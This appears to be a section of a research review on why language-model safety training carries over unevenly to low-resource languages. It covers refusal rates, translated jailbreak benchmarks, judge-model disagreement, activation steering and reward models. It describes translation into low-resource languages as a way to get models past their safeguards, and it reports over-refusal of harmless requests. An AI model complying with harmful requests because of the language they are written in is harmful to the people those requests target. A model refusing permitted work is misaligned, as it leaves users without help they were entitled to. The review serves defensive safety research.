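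Krasnodębska and colleagues also sorted the languages by the scale Ivanova uses. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the top class. Only 28% included one from Yoruba's class, 21% one from the class of Bashkir and Tajik, and 8% one from the lowest class. Testing is therefore rarest in the languages where Ivanova's results lead us to expect the worst behaviour.

African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of most other regions, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. *AfriGuard* fills part of this gap. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) also compares open models in English and Somali, with a native speaker checking a sample of the judge model's labels. But if nobody runs a new test on new models, its results soon go out of date. Many of the results in the review are for systems that their developers have since replaced, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.

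### How leading models behave now

Newer commercial models reliably refuse harmful requests in some high-resource languages. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine tests that used different combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese. This suggests that any gap between these three languages is small, but all three have far more text available than a low-resource language such as Tajik.

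Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The company measured the share of harmful requests for which the model's reply did not help with the harm, whether it refused or steered the user towards something safer. It also measured how often the model refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects:

| | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
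| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the API, with no standing instructions | 94.67% | 0% |
| On claude.ai, with the product's usual instructions | 99.53% | 0.34% |

Most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on the API (the interface other companies use to build the model into their products) came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 sometimes declined such a request but then gave practical details meant to reduce harm, and Anthropic, which graded strictly, counted many of these replies as failures.

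These figures combine all seven languages, but they still limit how large a gap between languages could be. On claude.ai, only 0.47% of the replies to harmful requests were unsafe. If each language had the same number of requests and every unsafe reply was in Hindi, the model would still have replied safely to about 97% of the harmful requests in Hindi. The API figure sets a much weaker limit, because the same calculation allows a safe-reply rate as low as 63% in one language.

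The results for harmless requests are easier to interpret, because an overall refusal rate of 0% through the API means the model refused practically none in any of the seven languages. This is much better than the results for small open models that refuse many harmless requests in some languages.

All seven languages have much more web text than Yoruba or Khmer, so the results do not show that the gap has closed in the languages where it was widest. Anthropic has also updated the tested model since then, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November version.

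Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's knowledge in many more languages than it tested its safety. The model averaged 94.0% on exam questions in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. A model that can answer exam questions in Yoruba can probably understand a harmful request in Yoruba, so it is unlikely to fail for the same reason as a model that barely knows the language. But it could still comply, and its Yoruba is good enough to make the answer useful.

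## How much of the measured gap comes from translated tests?

Bad translations probably explain only a small part of the safety gap between English and low-resource languages. When one team left out doubtful translations, a gap between English and Igbo fell only from 27.5 percentage points to 23.3. The method of scoring replies can matter much more, and it can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. Some commercial models are least safe in English, which bad translations cannot easily explain.

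### How a translated test can mislead

Suppose a tester translates "How do I hot-wire a car?" and the result means "How do I warm up a car?" A good model will explain how. If the tester counts refusals, this reply makes the model look unsafe. If a judge model checks for dangerous content, it will probably label the reply safe, although the tested model never received the harmful request.

Other errors also have different effects under the two ways of scoring:

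| Error | If the tester counts refusals | If the tester looks for harmful content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The translation makes a harmful request harmless, and the model answers it | Model looks less safe | Model usually looks safer |
| The model misunderstands the request and gives an irrelevant answer | Model looks less safe | Model looks safer |
| The model replies that it doesn't know the language | Model often looks safer | Model looks safer |
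| The judge misreads the reply | Either | Either |

The choice of scoring method can determine the result. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that gave three models 50 harmful requests in low-resource languages. A program that searched for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these 150 attacks as successful. A model trained to recognise harmful answers counted 62.7%, and a third, much stricter scorer counted 2.7%. Low-resource languages were the most effective of eight kinds of attack according to two scorers and the least effective according to the third.

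The researchers then read 50 replies from Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. The model had probably treated the request as a translation task. These replies contain no refusal, but they give the user no new information.

A model can also look safe in a language because it understands little of it. Aya 101, an open multilingual model, gave harmful answers 35 percentage points less often in Yoruba than in English. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) attributes this to the model's low comprehension score in Yoruba, 28%. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers more often in Yoruba (41%) than in English (18%).

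This problem isn't limited to languages with little text. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examined the harmless replies that four small open models gave to harmful requests when they had to answer in Chinese or Hindi. An automated check classed only 40.0% of these replies as genuine refusals. Another 51.5% either cited language difficulties or gave no usable answer.

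Azime and colleagues gave their judge model a separate label for replies that are harmless only because they are of poor quality. They also told it not to assume a model had handled a request safely just because the reply contained no dangerous details. Few of the older tests make this distinction.

### A formula for separating the causes

A single success rate cannot show whether a model is unsafe in general, struggles with a language, or received a bad translation. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate together how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Here the models are the students, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe reply is a correct answer.

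The team used MultiJail's 315 requests in ten languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 commercial models, most at several levels of randomness in word choice, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, which produced about 1.9 million replies. GPT-5.2 judged whether each reply was safe.

The researchers modelled the probability of a safe reply as:

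P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, and higher numbers into higher probabilities. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| θ | How safe the configuration is in general |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this configuration is in this language than in English |
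| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes requests in general |
| τ | How much harder this particular request is in this language than β and γ would predict |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

In an invented example, a configuration has θ = 0.9 and a fairly easy request has α = 1 and β = −2. In English, the expression in square brackets is 0.9 + 2 = 2.9, which gives a 95% chance of a safe reply. In another language with δ = 0 and γ = 0.2, it is 2.7, and the chance is 94%. If the request also has a τ of 1.5 in that language, the expression falls to 1.2 and the chance to 77%. The general difficulty of the language lowers the chance by about one percentage point, and the problem with this one request lowers it by another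 17.

A mistranslation can raise τ, but so can a correct translation of a request that seems less threatening in another culture. A high τ is therefore a reason to examine a request, but it doesn't prove that the translation is wrong.

The data alone can't separate γ from τ. If every Swahili request were half a point harder than its English version, raising γ by half a point would fit the results as well as raising every τ by half a point. To separate them, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests that behaved most similarly across languages and kept their τ close to zero. They also assumed that most other values of τ were small unless the data strongly suggested otherwise. So if all the Swahili translations are slightly clumsy, the formula counts most of the damage as an effect of the language (γ) rather than of the individual requests (τ).

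### Models that are least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave more unsafe replies in English than in any other language. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, from the US company xAI, all four from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and two of the five Claude configurations. OpenAI's models more often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with earlier studies.

The count of 22 overstates how widespread the pattern is, because it treats several settings of one model as separate cases. With only one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models. DeepSeek's result also matters little in practice. Its model gave unsafe replies only about 3% of the time across all ten languages, so the differences between languages cannot be large.

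Grok's difference is large. The table shows its unsafe replies in English and the three lowest-resource languages, before and after the researchers removed replies in which it had failed to understand the request:

| Language | Unsafe replies | After removing failures to understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 12.5% |

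Failure to understand explains very little of this gap. A smaller OpenAI model labelled only 2.2% of Grok's replies in the three low-resource languages as failures to understand. It may have missed some, because it was instructed to count any engagement with the content as understanding. But the researchers also compared by hand 300 pairs of replies from configurations that were least safe in English. They found detailed help in English and short refusals in the other languages, a pattern that a model that didn't understand would be unlikely to produce.

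Most of the difference comes from the versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first. They gave unsafe replies to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions.

In a second test, on part of the XSafety collection, English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations. That total was similar to the first test's, but it included eight more OpenAI configurations and eight fewer Grok ones. The researchers collected only one reply per request this time, so chance had more influence. The two tests are good evidence that some models are least safe in English, but weaker evidence about which ones.

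Nobody knows why some models fail more often in English. MultiJail started from English requests, which may be clearer than their translations and so draw more useful answers. But all the models received the same requests, so this doesn't explain why only some companies' models show the pattern. Companies may also have trained their models to balance helpfulness and caution differently. The pattern isn't confined to closed models, since Neuwinger and colleagues found an open Llama model most vulnerable in English, although two other open models, Olmo and Apertus, failed more often after translation.

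### What the bad translations did

Zhang and colleagues used four automatic measures of translation quality and found that better translations tended to have a slightly lower τ. The correlation was about −0.10, so translation quality accounts for about 1% of the variation in τ.

A bad translation can still have a noticeable effect. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translations and found 40 poor or unintelligible. The poor ones had an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for the good ones. In the invented example above, those values would give safe-reply rates of 89% and 93% respectively. The correlation is tiny partly because most translations were good enough and their τ varied for other reasons.

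A few errors changed the request completely:

| English request | What the translation asks | Safe replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How to hot-wire a car | How to warm up a car (Bengali) | 43% |
| How to "roofie", or drug, someone's drink | How to secretly drink someone else's drink (Chinese) | 91% |
| Which country we could nuke | Which country we could let build nuclear weapons (Bengali) | 69% |

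The researchers identified six such severe mistranslations among the requests with the highest τ. Models probably treated the Bengali question about the car as an ordinary one and answered it. The judge then labelled more than half of the replies unsafe.

Mistakes like this can also distort conclusions about which harms are most dangerous in other languages. Among the 100 highest values of τ, theft had the highest average of any category, at 4.02. The researchers suggest that models carry over concrete, physical harms from English less well than abstract ones such as discrimination. But at least eight of the 18 theft values come from the request about hot-wiring, in languages from Swahili to Chinese. Without those eight, the average for theft would be about 2.1, slightly lower than the average for discrimination.

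The 1% figure has other limits. It concerns differences between individual requests, so it would miss damage that affects every request in a language about equally. The native speakers did not check Swahili or Javanese, where the most requests had a high τ. People translated MultiJail, whereas many tests in smaller languages use uncorrected machine translations. Even so, the native speakers found noticeable faults in 11% of the translations they rated.

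A perfect translation can still change how dangerous a request seems. Of 30 requests with flawless translations but a very high τ, the native speakers judged that 12 contained ideas that fit poorly in the other culture. One asked for a person's US Social Security number, which a Bengali speaker may not recognise as sensitive. The sample is too small to tell how common such cases are.

Some of the original requests are not harmful even in English. In one, the user asks how to prevent criminals from using their credit card. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading. A model that refuses these requests gets undeserved credit for safety in any language.

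Models that receive the same translations don't always fail in similar ways, which suggests that translation is not the main cause of poor results. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) reports that, outside English, Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5-7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages tested. The translations may have contributed to both problems, but the difference between them must come from the models.

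### Can judge models read the replies?

Judge models disagree with each other more often in some low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini judge the same 9,450 replies. The models disagreed over whether a reply was safe 16.0% of the time in Javanese and 11.0% in Swahili, compared with 9.5% in English and 7.3% in Italian.

The choice of judge also changes the results. GPT-5.2 labelled 6.6% of the replies from one GPT-4o-mini configuration unsafe, while Claude labelled 9.7% unsafe. A gap of two or three points between languages could easily come from the judge. The gap of more than six points between Grok's results in English and Javanese is harder to explain that way.

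People can check the judge models' scores, but this is difficult in the languages where it matters most. Two evaluators scored 30 replies per language and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% and 97% of them overall. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but the team relied on Google Translate for the other languages, including Swahili and Javanese. If Google Translate turned a garbled reply into fluent text, the check would miss the problem.

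Nawal and colleagues had one native speaker each for English, Chinese and Hindi score 400 replies on a five-point scale. GPT-4o gave exactly the same score 85% of the time in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. The decline is modest, but Chinese and Hindi have far more text than Igbo or Lao. For lower-resource languages, the team compared the judge's labels on the original replies with its labels on English translations. The two agreed between 72% and 95% of the time. This agreement shows that the judge is consistent, but the same misunderstanding could affect both labels.

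### Requests that native speakers adapted

Even a corrected translation may not sound like something a local person would ask. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested whether this affects safety. They built LoDNA, a collection of harmful requests in Hausa, Amharic, Swahili and Twi (a language of Ghana). They first translated the requests from English with Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the results. Native speakers then rewrote the requests with local references and phrasing while keeping the harmful purpose.

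The researchers tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They considered judge models too unreliable in these languages, so they mainly studied the four models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a request. Subtracting the average activations for harmless English requests from the average for harmful ones gives a harmfulness direction, which describes how the two differ.

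The researchers calculated the same difference in each African language and measured how much of the English direction it retained:

retained share = (d_language · d_English) ÷ (d_English · d_English) × 100%

Here d is the difference in a language, and the raised dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding up the results. A share of 100% means that harmful requests in the language shift the activations along the English direction as far as they do in English. A share of 0% means no shift along it, and a negative share means a shift the opposite way. These are some of the results:

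| Model and language | Corrected translation | Local version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, Swahili | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5, Twi | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5, Hausa | 1.0% | −2.2% |
| Llama, Amharic | −7.4% | −7.6% |

All the results that Oppong and colleagues list for Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 were below 10%, except for Llama in Swahili. Corrected translations and local versions of the requests gave similar results. The models' average estimated probability of replying with a standard refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent, was 1.05% for the corrected translations and 1.15% for the local versions. On these measures, local phrasing made little difference to models that already barely connected the requests with what they had learned about harm in English.

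Native speakers corrected the translations before the test, so the experiment can't measure the effect of uncorrected ones. Poor comprehension could also explain much of the weak signal. The models often repeated themselves or switched languages, and they split many Amharic words into fragments that were hard to process. But incomprehension was not the only problem, since Mistral complied with one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili.

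Local references made more difference in a wider test of open models by Neuwinger and colleagues. Attacks with localised requests succeeded less often than translated ones against five of the seven leading models on one set of requests, and against six of the seven on another. But they succeeded more often against Apertus-8B and one version of Olmo. Testing only with translated requests could therefore overstate the danger from some models and understate it from others.

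### How much of the gap survives?

The best estimate comes from an experiment by Nawal and colleagues that avoids several of these problems. They gave ten models harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help carry it out. A program recorded whether the model fetched the page or declined to, so no judge had to interpret a reply, and a model's poor writing couldn't obscure what it had done.

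On average, the models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in six other languages: Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole. The rate in Igbo was 27.5 points higher than in English. When the researchers kept only the requests whose translations had passed their strictest check for meaning and harmful intent, the Igbo gap fell to 23.3 points, about 85% of its original size.

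Four closed models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless summary requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, their fetch rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The models were much worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones in Igbo, since only the rate for harmful requests rose.

Models sometimes fetched a page, read it and then refused to help with the crime. The closed models gave harmful answers after 46.5% of fetches in English, compared with an average of 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages. In the small open models, the rate fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages, mainly because the models did not understand the requests. Better measurement may therefore widen the known gap for capable models and show that some weak models only look safe.

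A smaller test also suggests that translation errors explain little of the gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Keeping only requests on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed the unsafe-answer rate in each language by at most 2.4 percentage points. However, nobody checked the judge's labels, and two translation programs can make the same mistake.

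Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, compared 79 languages and could not separate their ranking by risk from the effects of broken translations. Differences between models, however, remained after every control.

In models that have a gap, most of it therefore seems to be real, but its exact size is uncertain. The largest reported gaps, such as the one Ivanova found in Tajik, are the most likely to shrink once testers exclude useless replies. A fair test would need native speakers to write the requests and read the replies, and would count a reply as safe only if the model had understood the request it refused.

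## Why does safety training carry over unevenly between languages?

Small open models often detect signs of harm in a low-resource language, but too weakly to trigger a refusal. This is the best-supported explanation for the safety gap in such models, but models also misunderstand requests or miss the harm in them, and the mix of causes varies by model. The evidence comes mostly from open models because the most informative tests require access to a model's internal activations, which companies don't provide for closed models.

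### Where a refusal can fail

Suppose someone asks a chatbot in Khmer how to make a bomb, and it does not refuse. It may not have understood the question. It may have understood the request but not recognized it as harmful. Or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway, because the refusal behavior it learned in English did not carry over to Khmer.

These explanations have different remedies. A model that doesn't understand Khmer probably needs training on more Khmer text, whereas one that detects harm but doesn't refuse might need only a small adjustment. Refusal rates alone don't show which explanation is right. For example, the very high compliance that Ivanova found in Bashkir and Tajik is consistent with all three.

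*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that training models in English to avoid toxic text also made them less toxic in other languages. How well a model could match sentences in a language with their English translations predicted how much the training helped in that language. The study covered only languages with medium or large amounts of text, but the result suggests that safety training will carry over badly to a language that a model connects only loosely with English.

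### How the gap opened in Llama 2

An early experiment shows when the gap appears. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tested Meta's Llama 2 7B before and after safety training, with the same harmful requests in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The low-resource group was Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu. The researchers measured how many replies were harmful, leaving out irrelevant ones:

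| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |
| Finetuned on translated safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 66.0% | 78.0% |

The original model was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. Meta's training then lowered the rate of harmful responses by 41.8 percentage points in high-resource languages but only 23.4 in low-resource ones. The paper gives the high-resource reduction as 44.8 points, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource group's starting rate.

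Shen and colleagues trained a model on translated examples in both groups of languages, and the gap still appeared. They attribute it to pretraining, which included too little text in the smaller languages. Their direct test of this explanation is weak. When they gave the same finetuning to a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, its rate of harmful responses was 2.4 points lower in both groups, so the gap stayed the same size.

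Leaving out irrelevant replies also hides how often the model failed to understand. The study gives the share of relevant replies separately, and multiplying the averages gives a rough breakdown of all replies:

| | Refusals | Harmful answers | Irrelevant replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-resource, before safety training | 7% | 26% | 67% |
| High-resource, Meta's chat version | 58% | 32% | 9% |
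| Low-resource, before safety training | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Low-resource, Meta's chat version | 16% | 21% | 63% |

In low-resource languages, most of the chat version's replies had nothing to do with the request. It refused far less often than in high-resource languages, but a smaller share of its replies were harmful. Its main problem was therefore that it didn't understand the requests.

GPT-4, a much stronger model, gave relevant replies between 65% and 82% of the time in the low-resource languages that Shen and colleagues tested. Between 25% and 38% of these replies were harmful, compared with 2% or less in each high-resource language. GPT-4 was less likely to refuse in a low-resource language even when it understood the request well enough to respond.

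### Three newer models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for the cause inside three open models, using ten high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource languages. The last group consists of Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The models refused far fewer harmful requests in it:

| Model | Harmful refusal, high | Harmful refusal, medium | Harmful refusal, low | Harmless refusal, low |
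| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 9.9% |

The amount of text in a language does not explain all the differences. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese, a high-resource language, but 79.7% in Arabic, a medium-resource one.

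The true refusal rates in the low tier may be slightly lower than the measured rates. People checked 600 of the judge model's labels in these languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, the judge model had wrongly labeled a reply as a refusal.

The low refusal rate for harmless requests doesn't rule out poor understanding. Aziz and colleagues told the judge to count garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so a model that understood nothing and replied with nonsense would also have a low refusal rate for both harmful and harmless requests. To find out whether the models detected harm, the researchers had to examine the models' activations.

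### Measuring harm inside a model

Like Oppong and colleagues, Aziz's team calculated a harmfulness direction, the difference between the average numbers a model computes for harmful requests and for harmless ones. They used requests in all ten high-resource languages, took the numbers from one layer at the last token of each request, and scaled the direction to length 1.

An invented model with only two numbers per request shows how this works. Suppose harmful English requests average (4, 3) and harmless ones average (1, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Any request can now receive a harmfulness score:

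score = 0.6 × first number + 0.8 × second number

Applying this formula to English and Khmer might give the following:

| Requests | Average activations | Harmfulness score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, harmful | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| English, harmless | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| Khmer, harmful | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Khmer, harmless | (0, −1) | −0.8 |

If this model tends to refuse requests that score above 3, it will refuse the typical harmful request in English but not in Khmer. The Khmer scores still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Someone who could see them would only have to lower the Khmer cut-off to about 0.6, halfway between the two Khmer averages.

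### Scores that are too low to cause a refusal

The real models behaved much like the invented one. Aziz and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one in the same language. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was above 85% in most languages and well above 50% even in the worst case, although the direction came only from high-resource languages. In several cases, the scores separated the two kinds of request well, but the model still refused few of the harmful ones.

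Harmful requests scored lower on average in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refused. To test whether the lower scores affected refusals, the researchers added a multiple of the harmfulness direction to a model's activations as it processed harmful requests. In the invented example, adding two units of the direction to the Khmer average of (2, 1) gives (3.2, 2.6), which raises the score from 2 to 4. In the real models, this increased refusals in low-resource languages, which needed a larger addition than high-resource languages did.

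This supports the view that the models can refuse in these languages but receive too weak a signal. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models' responses are more uncertain in low-resource languages. If many harmful requests lie near the point where a model starts to refuse, chance or small differences in wording could decide whether it refuses.

### Are the signs of harm weaker?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, offer a rival explanation. They argue that models are less safe in other languages because they don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones as clearly as in English. They examined versions of the same three models and measured separation with the silhouette score. This score is higher when each request's activations are close to those of its own kind and far from those of the other kind. It can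 range from −1 to 1. The table compares it with how often the models complied with harmful requests:

| Model | Separation in English | Separation in German | Separation in Yoruba | Compliance in German | Compliance in Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 1.4% | 56.6% |

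Every model separated harmful and harmless requests best in English, as the explanation predicts. But two of the three scored higher in Yoruba than in German, although they complied with far more harmful requests in Yoruba. Separation on this measure therefore can't explain why models are so much less safe in Yoruba than in German. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba score is misleading, because the harmful requests in Yoruba are close to each other but not far from the harmless ones.

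The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The silhouette score depends on distances across all of a model's activations, while Aziz and colleagues looked only along the harmfulness direction. Two groups of requests can overlap in most directions and still differ consistently along one. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful requests that models answered usually lay between the harmless requests and the refused ones, which is where requests with lowered harmfulness scores would be.

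Oppong and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile, because harmful requests in African languages usually shifted a model's activations less than a tenth as far as English ones did. A small shift can still separate most harmful requests from harmless ones if it is consistent. But for Llama in Amharic, the average shift was slightly in the wrong direction, which should have made good separation impossible. The studies used different requests, and Oppong's team used a direction derived from English alone. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

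### Does a high score mean that the model recognises harm?

Aziz and colleagues took their harmful requests from collections of dangerous instructions and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of everyday tasks, so the two sets differ in topic as well as harmfulness. A model could separate them partly by topic, for instance by detecting words about weapons or hacking, without identifying what the user wants to do. It might then give a high score to a harmless question about the history of bombs. Pairs like those in *AfriGuard*, in which a harmful and a harmless request concern the same situation, would be a stricter test.

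Adding the direction makes models refuse, so it does more than track topics. But a program can detect signs of harm in a model's activations even if the model doesn't use them to choose its reply. The signs could be left over from processing individual words.

A second test used harmful requests from IndoSafety, a collection in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Native speakers wrote some of the requests and edited the others, and many concern local matters such as religious tensions or separatism. A classifier based on the high-resource languages and a few local examples missed only about 5% of these requests. The earlier results therefore probably did not depend on the wording of machine translations. But the harmless requests for training and testing the classifier still came from Alpaca, so differences in topic could have helped it here too.

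The separation was also weaker in some models than in others. Aziz and colleagues trained classifiers on scores along several harmfulness directions and graded them on missed and mistaken labels combined, where 100% is perfect. The average across the six low-resource languages was 90% for Gemma, 82% for Qwen and 72% for Llama. Classifiers for Llama also did worse when the researchers adjusted them with examples from one low-resource language and tested them on another. The researchers accept that where separation is weak, a model may need to learn to recognise harm in the language.

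### Strengthening the signal

If low scores cause many of the failures, raising them for the right requests should help. Aziz and colleagues built a repair that does this without retraining the model:

1. They combine the harmfulness directions of the ten high-resource languages, so the repair can use several signs of harm instead of one.
2. They train a simple classifier on requests in those languages, plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the low-resource language. These examples help set the score above which a request counts as harmful.
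3. When a new request exceeds this threshold, the program adds a fixed amount of the harmfulness direction to the model's activations, which makes a refusal more likely.

The method also adjusts the activations for requests that it classifies as harmless, to prevent needless refusals. Aziz and colleagues compared it with two earlier methods, CAST and AdaSteer, which they adapted to use the same examples. These are the averages for the three models in the six low-resource languages:

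| Method | Harmful refusal | Harmless refusal | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 points |
| Aziz and colleagues' repair | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 points |
| CAST | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 points |
| AdaSteer | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 points |

CAST made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, but did not make them better at telling the two apart. AdaSteer made them much worse at it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AdaSteer, which achieved a difference of about 29 points with its developers' original training data, though even that is worse than no repair.

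In high-resource languages, the unmodified models have an average difference of about 87 points. The repair therefore closes only roughly two fifths of the gap between the tiers, though this is a large improvement for 64 examples per language.

The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. With only high-resource examples, the repair raised the difference from 15.3 to 38.6 points for Qwen and from 60.1 to 75.6 for Gemma, but lowered it from 26.6 to 19.0 for Llama. Adding the 64 target-language examples raised Llama's difference to 41.5. A threshold that works in French or Chinese may be badly wrong in Khmer, and a developer can't know this without testing it on some Khmer examples.

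The repair also worked on the Indonesian collection, where it raised refusal of harmful requests from 6.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, 14.9% to 88.7% for Gemma and 16.2% to 60.4% for Llama. The starting rates are low partly because the collection includes subtle harms such as misleading claims, which are harder to recognise than requests for weapons. The figures don't measure how often the repaired models would refuse harmless requests.

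### What the repair leaves unsolved

The failures that remain help to separate the explanations. If the classifier does not flag a harmful request, the signs of harm were probably too weak or too different from those in other languages. If it flags the request and the model still doesn't refuse after the adjustment, the problem lies elsewhere. The table divides the harmful requests in the six low-resource languages by what happened after the repair:

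| Model | Flagged and refused | Flagged but not refused | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.2% | 25.3% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 26.2% | 32.2% |

Gemma refused nearly every request that the classifier flagged, so most of its remaining failures were on harmful requests that the classifier missed. Qwen more often failed to refuse requests that the classifier had flagged, and Llama had both problems.

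Qwen did worst in Amharic. The classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests, but Qwen refused only about 32%. It may have detected the harm without being able to act on it, or it may have produced nonsense, which the judge would count as a failure to refuse. Poor command of the language probably contributed, since Qwen answered only 26.2% of multiple-choice exam questions correctly in Amharic, barely more than the 25% or so expected from guessing.

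Exam scores don't reliably show whether a model understands a request, though. Gemma scored only 28.9% in Swahili, but without any repair it refused 86.2% of harmful Swahili requests and just 1.0% of harmless ones, so it must have understood enough to tell them apart. Recognising that a request is about a bomb takes much less skill than answering an exam question.

The same models also differ in how they represent language. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) broke activations down into separate features and identified those most closely associated with harmful replies, safe replies and particular languages. In Llama and Qwen, the safety features in the later layers pointed in directions similar to the language features, while in Gemma the two were mostly separate. This could help explain why Gemma's safety training carries over better, because a signal of harm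 that is tied to one language is less likely to work in another. However, three models are too few to establish the link, and the eight languages studied all have much more text than Khmer.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar also found that altering the safety features could make replies less fluent or even switch them to a different language. A repair that strengthens refusal could have similar side effects. Aziz and colleagues found that their repair did not lower exam scores, but those scores were near chance to begin with, so they could not have fallen much.

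A model that distinguishes less clearly between harmful and harmless requests can answer too many harmful ones or refuse too many harmless ones, depending on how readily it refuses. This could explain the results in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, where Llama refused too few harmful requests outside English while Qwen refused too many harmless ones.

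### Do reward models fail in low-resource languages?

Another possible cause lies in the training process itself. Many developers use a reward model, which scores replies so that the chatbot can learn to produce ones with higher scores. The reward model learns from pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. It usually treats the difference between two scores as a measure of how likely people are to prefer the first reply:

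P(first reply preferred) = σ(first score − second score)

*RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in Bodo, a language of northeast India. When a user asked how to hot-wire cars, a reward model gave the safe reply a score of −3.64 and the unsafe one −2.45. Applying σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), as before, to the difference of −1.19 gives the safe reply only a 23% chance of being preferred. The model ranked the same two replies correctly in English and Hindi.

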